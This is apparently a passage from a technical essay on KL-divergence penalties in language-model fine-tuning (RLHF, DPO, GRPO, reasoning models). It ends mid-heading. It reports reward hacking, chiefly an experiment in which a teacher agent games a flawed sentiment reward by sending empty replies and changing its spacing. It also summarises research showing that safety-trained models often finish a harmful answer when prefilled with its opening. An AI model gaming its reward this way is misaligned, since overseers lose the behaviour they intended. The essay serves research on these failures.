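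Often there is no penalty to normalise. Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a guide to the same library, gives a default coefficient of 0. At that setting, the program doesn't load the base policy. Hugging Face lists a coefficient of 0.001 in its recipe for reproducing DeepSeek's R1-Zero and 0 in its recipe for GSPO, a GRPO variant that uses whole-output probability ratios.

Another library, verl, offers either a fixed coefficient or a controller that adjusts the coefficient to keep the KL near a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. The total KL can grow with output length if the target is a per-token average, but not if it applies to the whole output.

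### DPO: a penalty on the total, without the penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains on pairs of outputs where people preferred one to the other. It uses no reward model and samples no outputs during training. Its loss contains no KL term, but is derived from the RLHF objective with a penalty on the total KL.

The derivation starts from the best policy for that objective, which multiplies the base probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$. Solving this for the reward gives

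$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\ln Z.$$

Every policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, which its log-ratios reveal. The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so the $\beta \ln Z$ terms cancel, and with them the need to compute $Z$. What remains is the loss

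$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right).$$

If people prefer the first output 9 times out of 10, the loss is lowest when the expression in brackets equals ln 9, or about 2.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios must then differ by about 22 nats, whether the outputs have 24 tokens or 2,400.

The loss constrains only the difference between the two outputs' log-ratios. Training can reach a difference of 22 nats by raising the preferred output's log-ratio by 22, or by lowering it by 10 and the rejected output's by 32. The loss doesn't measure the trained policy's total KL, which depends on the outputs the policy would write. The loss's connection to a KL penalty is exact only at the optimum.

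Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, points out a gap in the derivation. $Z$ sums over all possible outputs, so it may be infinite if outputs have no maximum length. Suppose the base policy ends its output with probability 1% at each token, so that outputs average 100 tokens. The total base probability of outputs of a given length is then multiplied by 0.99 with each extra token. If the reward grows by $c$ per token, each extra token also multiplies $e^{r/\beta}$ by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the sum diverges once $c$ exceeds about 0.001, or 0.1 per 100 tokens. No best policy exists then, because each extra token adds more reward than KL penalty. A maximum length makes $Z$ finite again, but the best policy still favours the longest outputs allowed.

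DPO lengthens outputs in practice. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with DPO on three preference datasets. Average length rose from 59 to 68 tokens on one dataset, from 203 to 248 on another and from 100 to 164 on the third.

Malladi assumes that the preferences come from another model whose score is proportional to length, and her remedy replaces each output's log-probability with its average per token. She calls the derivation hand-wavy and says she worked backwards from the answer. The result resembles SimPO, a 2024 method by Yu Meng and colleagues that also drops the base policy. She relates another variant, length-regularised DPO, to discounting later rewards. These corrections address a bias towards long answers but don't limit KL. SimPO has no base policy to measure it against, and a loss that compared average log-ratios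 would let the total difference grow with length.

### Token-level DPO

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) added up the forward KL position by position along the dataset's responses during DPO training on IMDb film reviews. The total rose much faster along the dispreferred responses than along the preferred ones, so DPO controlled the divergence poorly on the outputs it was teaching the model to avoid.

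Zeng and colleagues' method, TDPO, treats each token as a step with its own reward and penalty, and rebuilds the preference model on that basis. Its loss is the DPO loss with one extra term subtracted from the bracketed margin. This term grows as the forward KL along the dispreferred response rises above the forward KL along the preferred one. If training widens that gap, the loss rises and its gradient acts to narrow it. They acknowledge a side effect, which is that the part of the gradient that concerns the preferred response, taken alone, tends to increase the divergence there.

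They report that their method balanced following preferences and keeping outputs varied better than DPO did on controlled sentiment and single-turn dialogue, and that it produced higher-quality responses than either DPO or PPO. Zhang and Ba found similar results on search tasks, where forward KL outperformed reverse KL unless reverse KL had help keeping outputs varied, although they used a reinforcement learning method with a different loss.

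However, TDPO does not limit the total KL in either direction, because its prefixes come from the dataset rather than from the base policy or the trained policy. If the trained policy generates text unlike both the preferred and rejected responses, the loss has no term for it.

### Length growth under RLHF, and what it costs in KL

Singhal and colleagues used PPO for most of their experiments. They trained on questions with human-rated answers (WebGPT), technical questions with upvoted answers (Stack), and synthetic dialogue preferences (RLCD), with a KL coefficient of 0.04. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped outputs by length into 20-token bins and measured the gain within each bin. They also replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close an output was to a target length. Language models simulating human judges compared the trained models'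 outputs with the starting model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After PPO with triple the KL coefficient | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Share of the reward gain within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
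| Same, without the KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. Training on a reward for length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward on all three datasets, though the simulated judges may be biased toward longer answers.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than the length-only reward (141 tokens against 118) but a win rate of only 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also gave longer but worse answers on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely write. Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish without a penalty, which fits this suggestion.

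Extra length by itself adds very little KL. If the base policy stops with probability 1% at each token, and a trained policy differs only in stopping half as often, the trained policy's outputs are twice as long on average and its total KL is 0.31 nats. At a coefficient of 0.04, that is a penalty of about 0.01 points. Selecting the longest of eight samples also adds little KL, at most 1.2 nats in total, and it raised average length from 100 to 141 tokens on WebGPT and from 59 to 117 on RLCD. Even at the tripled coefficient of 0.12, the penalty for 1.2 nats is 0.14 points, while PPO's reward gains on the three datasets were between 0.82 and 0.94.

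The larger penalty comes from the policy's other differences from the base at each token. If the WebGPT policy diverged by 0.05 nats per token, its 130 extra tokens would add 6.5 nats, or 0.26 points at a coefficient of 0.04. A penalty on the total would count this divergence, though it would still be well below the gain. A token-level loss would penalize the decision to keep writing only for the tiny divergence from not stopping, because it leaves out the part of the gradient that accounts for divergence at later tokens.

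KL need not rise with output length. In the runs by Singhal and colleagues, it usually fell during the second half of training, once the policy had gained most of the available reward and the penalty pulled it back towards the starting model.

Tripling the KL penalty coefficient shortened answers sharply on WebGPT but hardly changed their length on the other two datasets, and the judges preferred the standard PPO model on all three. Correcting the reward model worked better on Stack. Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones. Average length then fell to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203, and the judges preferred the result to standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change left the reward model with an accuracy of 52.6%, barely better than chance.

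## Long reasoning outputs: penalties weakened or removed, and where the divergence falls

The answers in Singhal and colleagues' PPO experiments grew by at most 130 tokens. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, produce far more text. In *ARES*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 22,619 tokens per answer on the 2025 AIME. At the 57% policy's 0.0098 nats per token, an output of that length would have a total KL of about 222 nats.

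Reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and no reward model scores the text. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a common version, in which the model writes its final answer between two tags and earns the reward only if that answer exactly matches the known one.

Over-optimisation in RLHF comes from errors in the reward model. When the reward comes from a program that compares two answers, there are few errors to exploit, so the case for a KL penalty is weaker. Lambert links the penalty's shrinking role to this difference in *Lecture 10* of a course on training models after pretraining.

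The checker scores only the final answer, so two lines of reasoning that end in the same answer earn the same reward, whether or not a person could follow them. With a penalty on the total KL, the best policy keeps the base policy's probability for any token that makes no difference to the result. Without the penalty, all policies that always reach the right answer are equally good, however far their reasoning has moved from the base policy's.

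### GRPO's shrinking coefficient

Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). To score each output against the others for the same prompt, GRPO turns its reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Shao and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.04 for outputs of up to 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek then used GRPO with checkable rewards to train DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Hugging Face's recipe for reproducing the R1-Zero stage sets the coefficient to 0.001.

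For a pass-or-fail reward, the earlier bound (reward gain divided by the KL coefficient) allows a total KL of up to 25 nats at a coefficient of 0.04 and 1,000 nats at 0.001. Over 10,000 tokens, 1,000 nats averages 0.1 nats per token, ten times the 57% policy's figure. GRPO's token-level loss doesn't guarantee even this bound.

Dividing the reward by the group's standard deviation weakens the penalty further, because it has the same effect as multiplying the coefficient by that standard deviation. If a share $s$ of the group is correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. When half the outputs are correct, the effective coefficient is half the stated one. When one in 16 is correct, it is about a quarter, so a stated coefficient of 0.001 becomes 0.00024. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original reward, on problems the policy almost always fails or almost always solves.

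### Training with no penalty

The objective in *DAPO* keeps GRPO's normalised advantage and PPO's clipped ratios but has no KL term. Qiying Yu and colleagues left it out as unnecessary, arguing that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas a model learning long reasoning has to move a long way from where it started. Their argument explains why the penalty gets in the way, but it gives no evidence that a large divergence is harmless.

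*UloRL* (2025), which trains models on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* uses DAPO as its default algorithm. Without the KL term, DAPO limits policy updates only by clipping the probability ratio, to between 0.8 and 1.28 in the standard recipe, which doesn't keep the policy close to the base.

Lambert describes an open GRPO run with a KL coefficient of zero, which trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with no supervised fine-tuning first. Over about a million episodes the reward climbed, while the KL from the base policy rose and then wandered. Lambert calls this a healthy shape and adds that a very large KL usually points to a bug or a broken model. He gives neither a value in nats nor an output length, so the total divergence can't be worked out from his account. One would expect the KL to wander under an objective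 that scores many policies equally, though noise in the estimate could also produce the wandering.

The most recent open training reports also leave out the KL penalty, according to Lambert's summary of them. GLM-5 (2026) dropped it to speed up improvement. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, with no penalty and no base policy. TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, provides the most useful evidence because its developers, Lambert among them, measured the trade-off. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose a coefficient of zero. Some code still includes the penalty, such as open-instruct, the library behind the OLMo run, which has a fixed coefficient of 0.05.

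These developers worry more about drift from the policy that generated the training text than about drift from the starting model. Their replacements for the penalty resemble Trust Region Masking. For example, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) estimates the total variation distance between the generating policy and the policy being trained at each token, and drops tokens where that distance is too large.

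Training without a penalty may still keep a policy fairly close to its base. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones with a low KL from the original, because it learns from text the policy itself wrote. They also found that the KL on the new task's data predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model forgot, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' result that a KL penalty on the new task's prompts did not reliably prevent forgetting, because a quantity can predict forgetting across ordinary training runs even if penalizing it directly works poorly.

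### Resetting the base policy

In *ProRL* (2025), a study of unusually long reinforcement learning runs, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA started from a model that could already write long chains of reasoning. They kept a small KL penalty because it made training more stable. As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and progress slowed, so from time to time they replaced the base policy in the penalty with a recent copy of the trained policy.

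The formula for the best policy under a penalty on the total shows what a reset does. If the first stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The second stage starts from that policy and multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $k$ completed stages,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is exactly the policy that a single run would reach with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Ten stages at 0.001 have the same end point as one stage at 0.0001. Real stages stop before they reach the optimum, so the match is only approximate in practice.

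Suppose the original policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, and the coefficient is 0.1. Each stage multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The first stage raises the success rate to 2.2%, with a total KL of 0.19 nats from the original policy. The second raises it to 99.8%, with a total KL of 3.8 nats from the policy at the reset. The final policy is 13.8 nats from the original, although the KLs of the two stages sum to only 4.0 nats. Each reset sets the measured KL back to zero. The penalty still limits the KL of each stage to the reward gain divided by the coefficient, but no fixed limit on the distance from the original policy holds for every number of resets.

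### The first tokens of a refusal

Most of the totals so far come from multiplying a per-token figure by a length, which assumes the divergence is spread fairly evenly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found a case where it isn't. They measured the per-token KL between safety-trained chat models and their pretrained versions along harmful answers to harmful requests. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

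Like the measurement, the models' behaviour showed that safety training had mostly changed how a reply starts. When Qi and colleagues made a pretrained Llama model begin its reply with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", it usually went on to refuse, and the longer phrases reduced the share of harmful answers from about two-thirds to a few per cent. When they made the safety-trained model begin with the opening of a harmful answer, it completed that answer about half the time.

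Summing the measured curve doesn't give the total KL, because the curve's prefixes come from harmful answers that the safety-trained model would almost never write. That model mostly refuses, but the total KL is probably concentrated at the start of its refusals too, since the pretrained model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun.

Because the divergence is concentrated in the opening tokens, a per-token average is a poor safeguard for a developer fine-tuning a safe model. If the safe model complies with a harmful request one time in a thousand, a policy that always complies can have a total KL of only 6.9 nats from it, nearly all at the opening, which averages 0.014 nats per token over a 500-token reply. Qi and colleagues responded with a fine-tuning loss that keeps the first five tokens much closer to the safe model than later ones.

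### A few hundred tokens out of thousands

*Sparse but Critical* looks for the same kind of concentration in mathematical reasoning. Meng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and one with GRPO in the SimpleRL project. They had the trained versions answer AIME problems and compared the models' next-token distributions at every position.

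The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far each of two distributions is from their average. It treats the two symmetrically and cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Between the trained model and its base policy, it was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. The DAPO model stayed close to the base policy at most positions even though nothing in its objective kept it there. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to imitate written solutions had changed at many more positions.

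The divergence was highest near the beginning of an answer, fell through the middle and rose a little towards the end, where the model formats its result and stops. This partly agrees with Qi and colleagues, but individual answers also had spikes scattered throughout.

To test whether the spikes mattered, Meng and colleagues had the base model write an answer, but let the trained model choose each token where the JS divergence between the two models was above a threshold. They repeated this with different limits on the number of switches. Once the limit was reached, the base model finished alone.

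The table gives the number of switches at which the mixture roughly matched the trained model's accuracy. The trained model often picked the token that the base model would have picked, so fewer tokens changed than there were switches. The last column gives a lower bound on the mixture's total KL from the base policy. The KL divergence between any two distributions is at least $2/\ln 2$, or about 2.9, times their JS divergence, so every switch adds at least 2.9 times the threshold.

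| Trained model and exam | Accuracy, base model to mixture | JS threshold | Tokens switched | Tokens changed | Total KL, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8% to over 25% | 0.03 | 75 (7.6%) | 38 | 6.5 nats |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5% to over 14% | 0.05 | 26 (3.0%) | 13 | 3.8 nats |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8% to over 44% | 0.08 | 410 (11.9%) | 280 | 95 nats |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5% to over 33% | 0.10 | 326 (9.2%) | 230 | 94 nats |

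In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the output and the base model took over where the two disagreed. For the DAPO model on AIME 2024, letting the base model choose 258 tokens (14.9%) cut accuracy from 44.8% to under 8.5%. For the SimpleRL model, 51 tokens lowered it from 25.5% to about the base model's level. In both experiments, accuracy changed gradually as the number of switches grew, so no single token decided the result.

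The DAPO mixture switched only about 12% of its tokens, but the two models differed noticeably at fewer than 17% of positions, so the switches covered most of the places where the models disagreed.

The DAPO mixture's figures imply answers of about 3,450 tokens on AIME 2024 and an average divergence of at least 0.027 nats per token. The SimpleRL mixture's answers on the same exam were about 1,000 tokens long and averaged at least 0.007. In both cases, the total divergence far exceeds what the gain in accuracy requires. By the inequality for a single event, raising average accuracy from 8.2% to 44% takes at least 0.46 nats. The real minimum is higher if the base model almost never solves some of the problems, but 0.46 nats is far below the DAPO mixture's total of at least 95.

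Meng and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, and the lower limits apply to the models sampled this way. This truncation can exaggerate small differences. Suppose one model gives token A 71% and another gives A 69% and B 20%. The KL between those choices is about 0.001 nats. After truncation, the first model always picks A and the second picks B more than a fifth of the time, so the JS divergence is 0.085, above the threshold of 0.08. Meng and colleagues found the same sparse pattern without truncation, but the total over the full distributions could be well below 95 nats.

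They also prove a bound on how far the mixture can be from the trained model, similar to the KL version described earlier. The JS divergence between the two distributions over whole answers is at most the threshold times the expected number of unswitched tokens. For the DAPO mixture, that is 0.08 times about 3,000, or roughly 240, but JS divergence never exceeds 0.69. The bound is uninformative once the expected number of unswitched tokens reaches nine. It also assumes a weighted form of the JS divergence, whereas the experiments used the ordinary form. The theorem therefore adds nothing at these lengths, and the evidence that the mixture behaves like the trained model is its accuracy.

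Where the two models disagreed, the trained model's top token was usually already likely under the base model. For the DAPO model, it was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80% of the time, and its base probability was below 1% only about 5% of the time. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 100% adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, while raising it from 30% to 100% adds 1.2. Most of the total divergence comes from many changes of 1.2 nats or less.

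### From an average to a total

Even when KL divergence is concentrated in a few tokens, the total can keep growing if longer outputs contain more divergent tokens.

If the divergence is concentrated in a fixed number of opening tokens, extrapolating linearly from a short sample greatly overstates the total for a long one. Suppose each of the first five tokens diverges by 1 nat and every later token by 0.001. A 100-token sample averages 0.051 nats per token, which predicts 510 nats at 10,000 tokens, while the actual total is 15.

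If divergent tokens make up a steady share of the output, total KL grows linearly with length on average, even though almost every token has a KL near zero. The comparison between the two mixtures is weak evidence for this pattern, since the longer answers had more switched tokens, both in number and as a share of the answer. But the two models were trained differently, so length may not be the cause. Most of the charts in *Sparse but Critical* plot tokens by their relative position in the answer, so they don't show whether the early peak lasts for twenty tokens or for 2% of the text.

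Sparse divergence also makes the average hard to estimate. If one token in a thousand contributes 5 nats and the rest contribute nothing, the average is 0.005 nats per token, or 50 nats over a 10,000-token output. A 500-token sample would contain no divergent tokens 61% of the time, giving an average of exactly zero. To find the total for long outputs, a developer has to measure it on long outputs written by the trained policy and compare several lengths.

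### Does a KL budget limit the length of reasoning?

Chen and colleagues turn the relationship around. They argue that the KL term is a "thinking budget", which limits how long a policy can reason because longer reasoning uses up divergence. They treat the KL coefficient as the price that enforces a cap on the total KL, and then apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For an output of length $L$ and any positive number $\eta$,

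$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[L] \le \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\eta L}\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big).$$

A cap on the total KL therefore caps the average length, provided that very long outputs are rare enough under the base policy. This limit can be very loose. If the base policy has a constant chance of stopping at each token and averages 1,000 tokens, a total of 1 nat allows an average of about 3,100 tokens, and 10 nats allows about 13,600. The limit is tighter if the base policy's lengths vary less. If they are normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300, 10 nats allows an average of about 2,340.

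Chen and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in average length to the maximum length times $\sqrt{2 \times \text{total KL}}$. Their training runs allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens, so at a total KL of half a nat, the bound already equals that maximum.

The larger problem is that their training doesn't cap the total KL. The loss divides the KL by the output's length, and a controller adjusts the coefficient to keep this per-token average near a target. A target of 0.01 nats per token allows about 2.8 nats in a 279-token answer and 226 in a 22,619-token answer. A policy can therefore increase its allowed KL by writing more, which is the opposite of the effect the theorem describes.

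Two further choices loosen the link between KL and length. The method relaxes the penalty in stretches where the model is unusually uncertain, because it treats them as places where exploration is useful, and the controller excludes them when measuring the KL. Chen and colleagues also keep the KL out of the reward, since adding it would make the advantages noisier. Their KL loss is therefore token-level, so a decision to keep reasoning is penalized only for the KL at its own token.

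They compared the model after its supervised stage with the same model after reinforcement learning, and found that the trained model's output length depended on the problem.

| Test | Length before | Length after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 332 | 279 | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 3,012 | 2,258 | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 10,282 | 12,893 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
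| AIME 2025 | 17,895 | 22,619 | 55.0% | 61.7% |

Answers became shorter on the easier tests and about a quarter longer on the two hardest. The reward is the more likely explanation. When an answer is wrong, the reward penalises having too many uncertain stretches on problems the model usually solves, and having too few on problems it usually fails.

The KL term seemed to contribute something. Chen and colleagues trained the model with and without each component, and the version with both the KL term and the reward for uncertainty had the shortest responses during training. Plain GRPO averaged 53.4% on four visual mathematics tests. Adding the adaptive KL term raised the average to 54.7%, adding the new reward raised it to 55.2%, and adding both raised it to 55.7%. The KL term therefore added 1.3 points on its own but only 0.5 on top of the reward.

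## An experiment with a fixed total budget: a language model playing a teacher

The controller in *ARES* keeps the average KL per token near a target, so longer answers can diverge more in total. Cohen and colleagues instead gave a language model a fixed KL budget, in nats, for a whole conversation. They trained it on a flawed reward, then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget. The figures below come from their 2024 preprint, which was published with the same abstract in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

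### The conversation and its reward

The agent plays a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, writes the student's lines and is also the base policy for the teacher's. Cohen and colleagues used the pretrained version, which was trained only to predict text.

After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scores the reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent receives that score as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript, including a short opening passage, reaches 256 tokens. There is no discounting, so a reward in the last exchange counts as much as one in the first.

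The reward has a common flaw. A cheerful student is probably a sign of good teaching as long as the teacher talks roughly as people do, but nobody would want a teacher to maximise cheerfulness by any available means. The agent collects a reward for every reply, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Suppose 200 tokens remain after the opening, and an exchange in which neither side says anything takes 8 tokens for speaker labels and line breaks. The agent can then fit in 25 silent exchanges and earn 12.5 points, whereas five cheerful exchanges of 40 tokens each would earn at most 5.

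### Why a fixed penalty failed

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a constant penalty on the KL at each token, but could not find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the coefficient enough to prevent this, the agent never started learning.

The formula for the best policy under a penalty suggests why a good setting is hard to find. In the example above, silence earns 7.5 points more than cheerful conversation. Suppose those are the only two ways an episode can go, and that the base policy's odds of silence are $e^{-10}$. The best policy multiplies these odds by $e^{7.5/\beta}$. With a coefficient of $\beta = 1$, it is silent in about 8% of episodes, and with $\beta = 0.5$, in more than 99%. But $\beta = 1$ also limits the small improvements that training has to start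 with. If a slightly warmer reply earns 0.1 points more, this outweighs the penalty only if the total KL is below 0.1 nats.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for language models in general. A fixed KL term has little effect while the model is close to the base policy and hinders progress when the task requires a larger change, but training without one often leads to incoherent text.

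### Enforcing a total for each episode

Cohen and colleagues therefore built the limit into the policy itself. For each token the agent writes, the program goes through five steps:

1. The base model computes its probability for each of the 32,000 possible next tokens.
2. A single trained layer reads the base model's last three layers of internal activations, along with the fraction of the episode that remains, and produces a score for each token. Adding these scores to the base model's logits gives a proposed distribution, $\tilde\pi$.
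3. The same layer produces one extra number, which the program converts to a fraction between 0 and 1. Multiplying this fraction by the nats left in the budget gives the target KL for this token.
4. The program mixes the proposal with the base policy, $\pi = w\,\tilde\pi + (1-w)\,\pi_0$, and searches for the weight $w$ at which the KL of the mixture from the base policy equals the target. The KL is zero at $w = 0$ and rises with $w$, so a binary search finds the right value. If even the pure proposal falls short of the target, the program uses it unmixed.
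5. The agent samples a token from the mixture, and the program subtracts that token's log-ratio from the remaining budget.

Suppose the full 10 nats remain, the fraction is 1/16, and the proposal puts all its weight on a token with a base probability of 0.1%. The target is 0.625 nats, which lets the token's probability rise to about 15%. If the agent samples it, the log-ratio is 5.0 nats, which uses half the budget. If the agent samples something else, the log-ratio is slightly negative, so the remaining budget rises to about 10.2 nats.

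Because step 5 uses the log-ratio of the sampled token, the program tracks the budget separately for each episode, whereas the controllers in RLHF track only an average over many outputs. Lambert traces these controllers back to the first version of PPO, one variant of which doubled the coefficient when the KL from the previous policy was too high. Tracking each episode largely prevents extreme episodes, which an average can hide. The program also has no KL coefficient, so there is no penalty for a large reward to outweigh.

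The average total can still end up somewhat above the nominal budget, because the log-ratio of the token the agent samples can exceed the target even though the KL at each token cannot. With 3 nats left and the same fraction, the token in the example could rise to about 6%, and sampling it would use 4.1 nats.

Cohen and colleagues trained the agents with PPO for 6 million steps, raising the budget from zero to its final value over the first 3 million. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying what a well-trained agent does with 10 nats, but it means the results don't show how often training would end in the behaviour described next.

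### Silence, and what it costs

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, and this continued until the episode ended. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more rewards. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour and used almost its whole budget to do so, but it could not force the student's replies to be empty, and it kept the double spacing.

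In both cases the first few replies accounted for much of the divergence, and staying silent after that added little. The base policy predicts text, and after several blank exchanges the best prediction is another blank exchange. The agent has to diverge sharply from the base policy to start the pattern, but the base policy then continues it mostly on its own.

An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose the base policy predicts as if one transcript in a thousand had a silent teacher, who leaves 99% of replies empty, while every other teacher leaves 1% of replies empty. An agent that always stays silent then has the following KL at each reply:

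| Reply | Base probability that it is empty | KL |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 4.5 nats |
| Second | 9.8% | 2.3 nats |
| Third | 90% | 0.1 nats |
| Each later one | 99% | 0.01 nats |

Twenty silent replies add up to 7.1 nats of KL divergence, and forty add up to 7.3. About 6.9 nats of either total, the natural logarithm of 1,000, arises only once, from making the transcript look like one with a silent teacher. By contrast, the total for a steady tilt such as the 57% policy doubles when the length doubles.

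The student's lines help keep the pattern going. They come from the environment, so they add nothing to the agent's KL, but they are part of the text the base policy uses to predict the teacher's next line. Cohen and colleagues generated them at a temperature of 0.05, so the student model nearly always picked its most probable token. A student with more varied replies might have broken the silence more often and forced the agent to diverge from the base policy again.

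The architecture may explain part of the early budget use. At the start of training, the network allots 1/16 of the remaining budget to each token. If that fraction never changed, and the proposal differed enough from the base policy to use it, the agent would on average use half its budget in the first 11 tokens and 96% in the first 50. Training can change the fraction, and an agent has good reason to start a high-reward pattern early, but the experiment does not separate the learned timing from the initial setting. Later silence adds little KL either way, because the base policy already gives it high probability.

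To compare the quality of the conversations, Cohen and colleagues showed pairs of transcripts to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and asked which teacher's behaviour was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% to 11.3% | base model, 96.0% to 4.0% |
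| Base model against 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% to 15.3% | base model, 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% to 17.7% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% to 14.3% |

The less optimised policy won every comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge, but it is not difficult to tell which of two teachers is worse when one of them says nothing. The reported margins of error, between 2 and 5 percentage points, correspond to about 300 pairs per comparison. They account for chance in which transcripts were compared but not for variation between training runs, and each budget had only three usable runs.

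### The same total over twice the length

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL per token. If the teacher's tilt away from the base policy were steady, this would make it look less different at any point in the conversation. For example, suppose the base policy is equally likely to choose either of two options at each step. With a total budget of 10 nats, a policy can choose one option 64% of the time over 256 steps, but only about 60% of the time over 512 steps.

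With a budget of 10 nats, however, the teacher's empty replies were about as frequent in the longer episodes as in the shorter ones, and with 20 nats they were more frequent in the longer episodes. The averages in the table below are the budget divided by the length of the transcript.

| Budget | Transcript length | Average KL per token | Empty replies from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 256 tokens | 0.039 nats | partial success |
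| 10 nats | 512 tokens | 0.020 nats | about as frequent as at 256 |
| 20 nats | 256 tokens | 0.078 nats | teacher settles into silence |
| 20 nats | 512 tokens | 0.039 nats | more frequent than at 256 |

The first and last rows of the table show that the average KL per token predicts behaviour poorly. The 10-nat agent at 256 tokens and the 20-nat agent at 512 have the same average, but the first was silent only part of the time, while the second was silent more often than the 20-nat agent in short episodes. The true averages are higher than those in the table because the agent writes only some of the tokens. If it writes half of them, every figure in the column doubles, but the comparison between the rows stays the same.

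The average is misleading because it divides the KL from a one-time switch by an unrelated length. In the invented example, 20 silent replies average 0.36 nats each and 40 average 0.18, although the teacher is equally silent in both. A longer episode also contains more conversation after the switch. If a teacher gives three ordinary replies and then only empty ones, it is silent 87% of the time with 20 empty replies and 94% with 50. The reward for switching also grows, since each further silent exchange earns another half point, while the budget needed for the switch hardly changes.

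The 512-token agents were the 256-token agents after another 3 million steps of training, so some of the extra silence at 20 nats could come from the additional training rather than the longer episodes. Cohen and colleagues say that 3 million steps were plenty for the agents to reach apparent convergence, but they don't report a control group that trained for the same number of steps on short episodes. The extra training is unlikely to explain the result at 10 nats, where the frequency stayed the same while the average KL fell by half.

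Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL instead of per-token KL. By that measure their own budgets are not unusually large, since the final summarisation models of Stiennon and colleagues had similar totals on outputs of at most 48 tokens. Over 256 tokens, the same totals would give a per-token average five times smaller but would still allow a change like the teacher's.

### From 10 nats to one in 22,000

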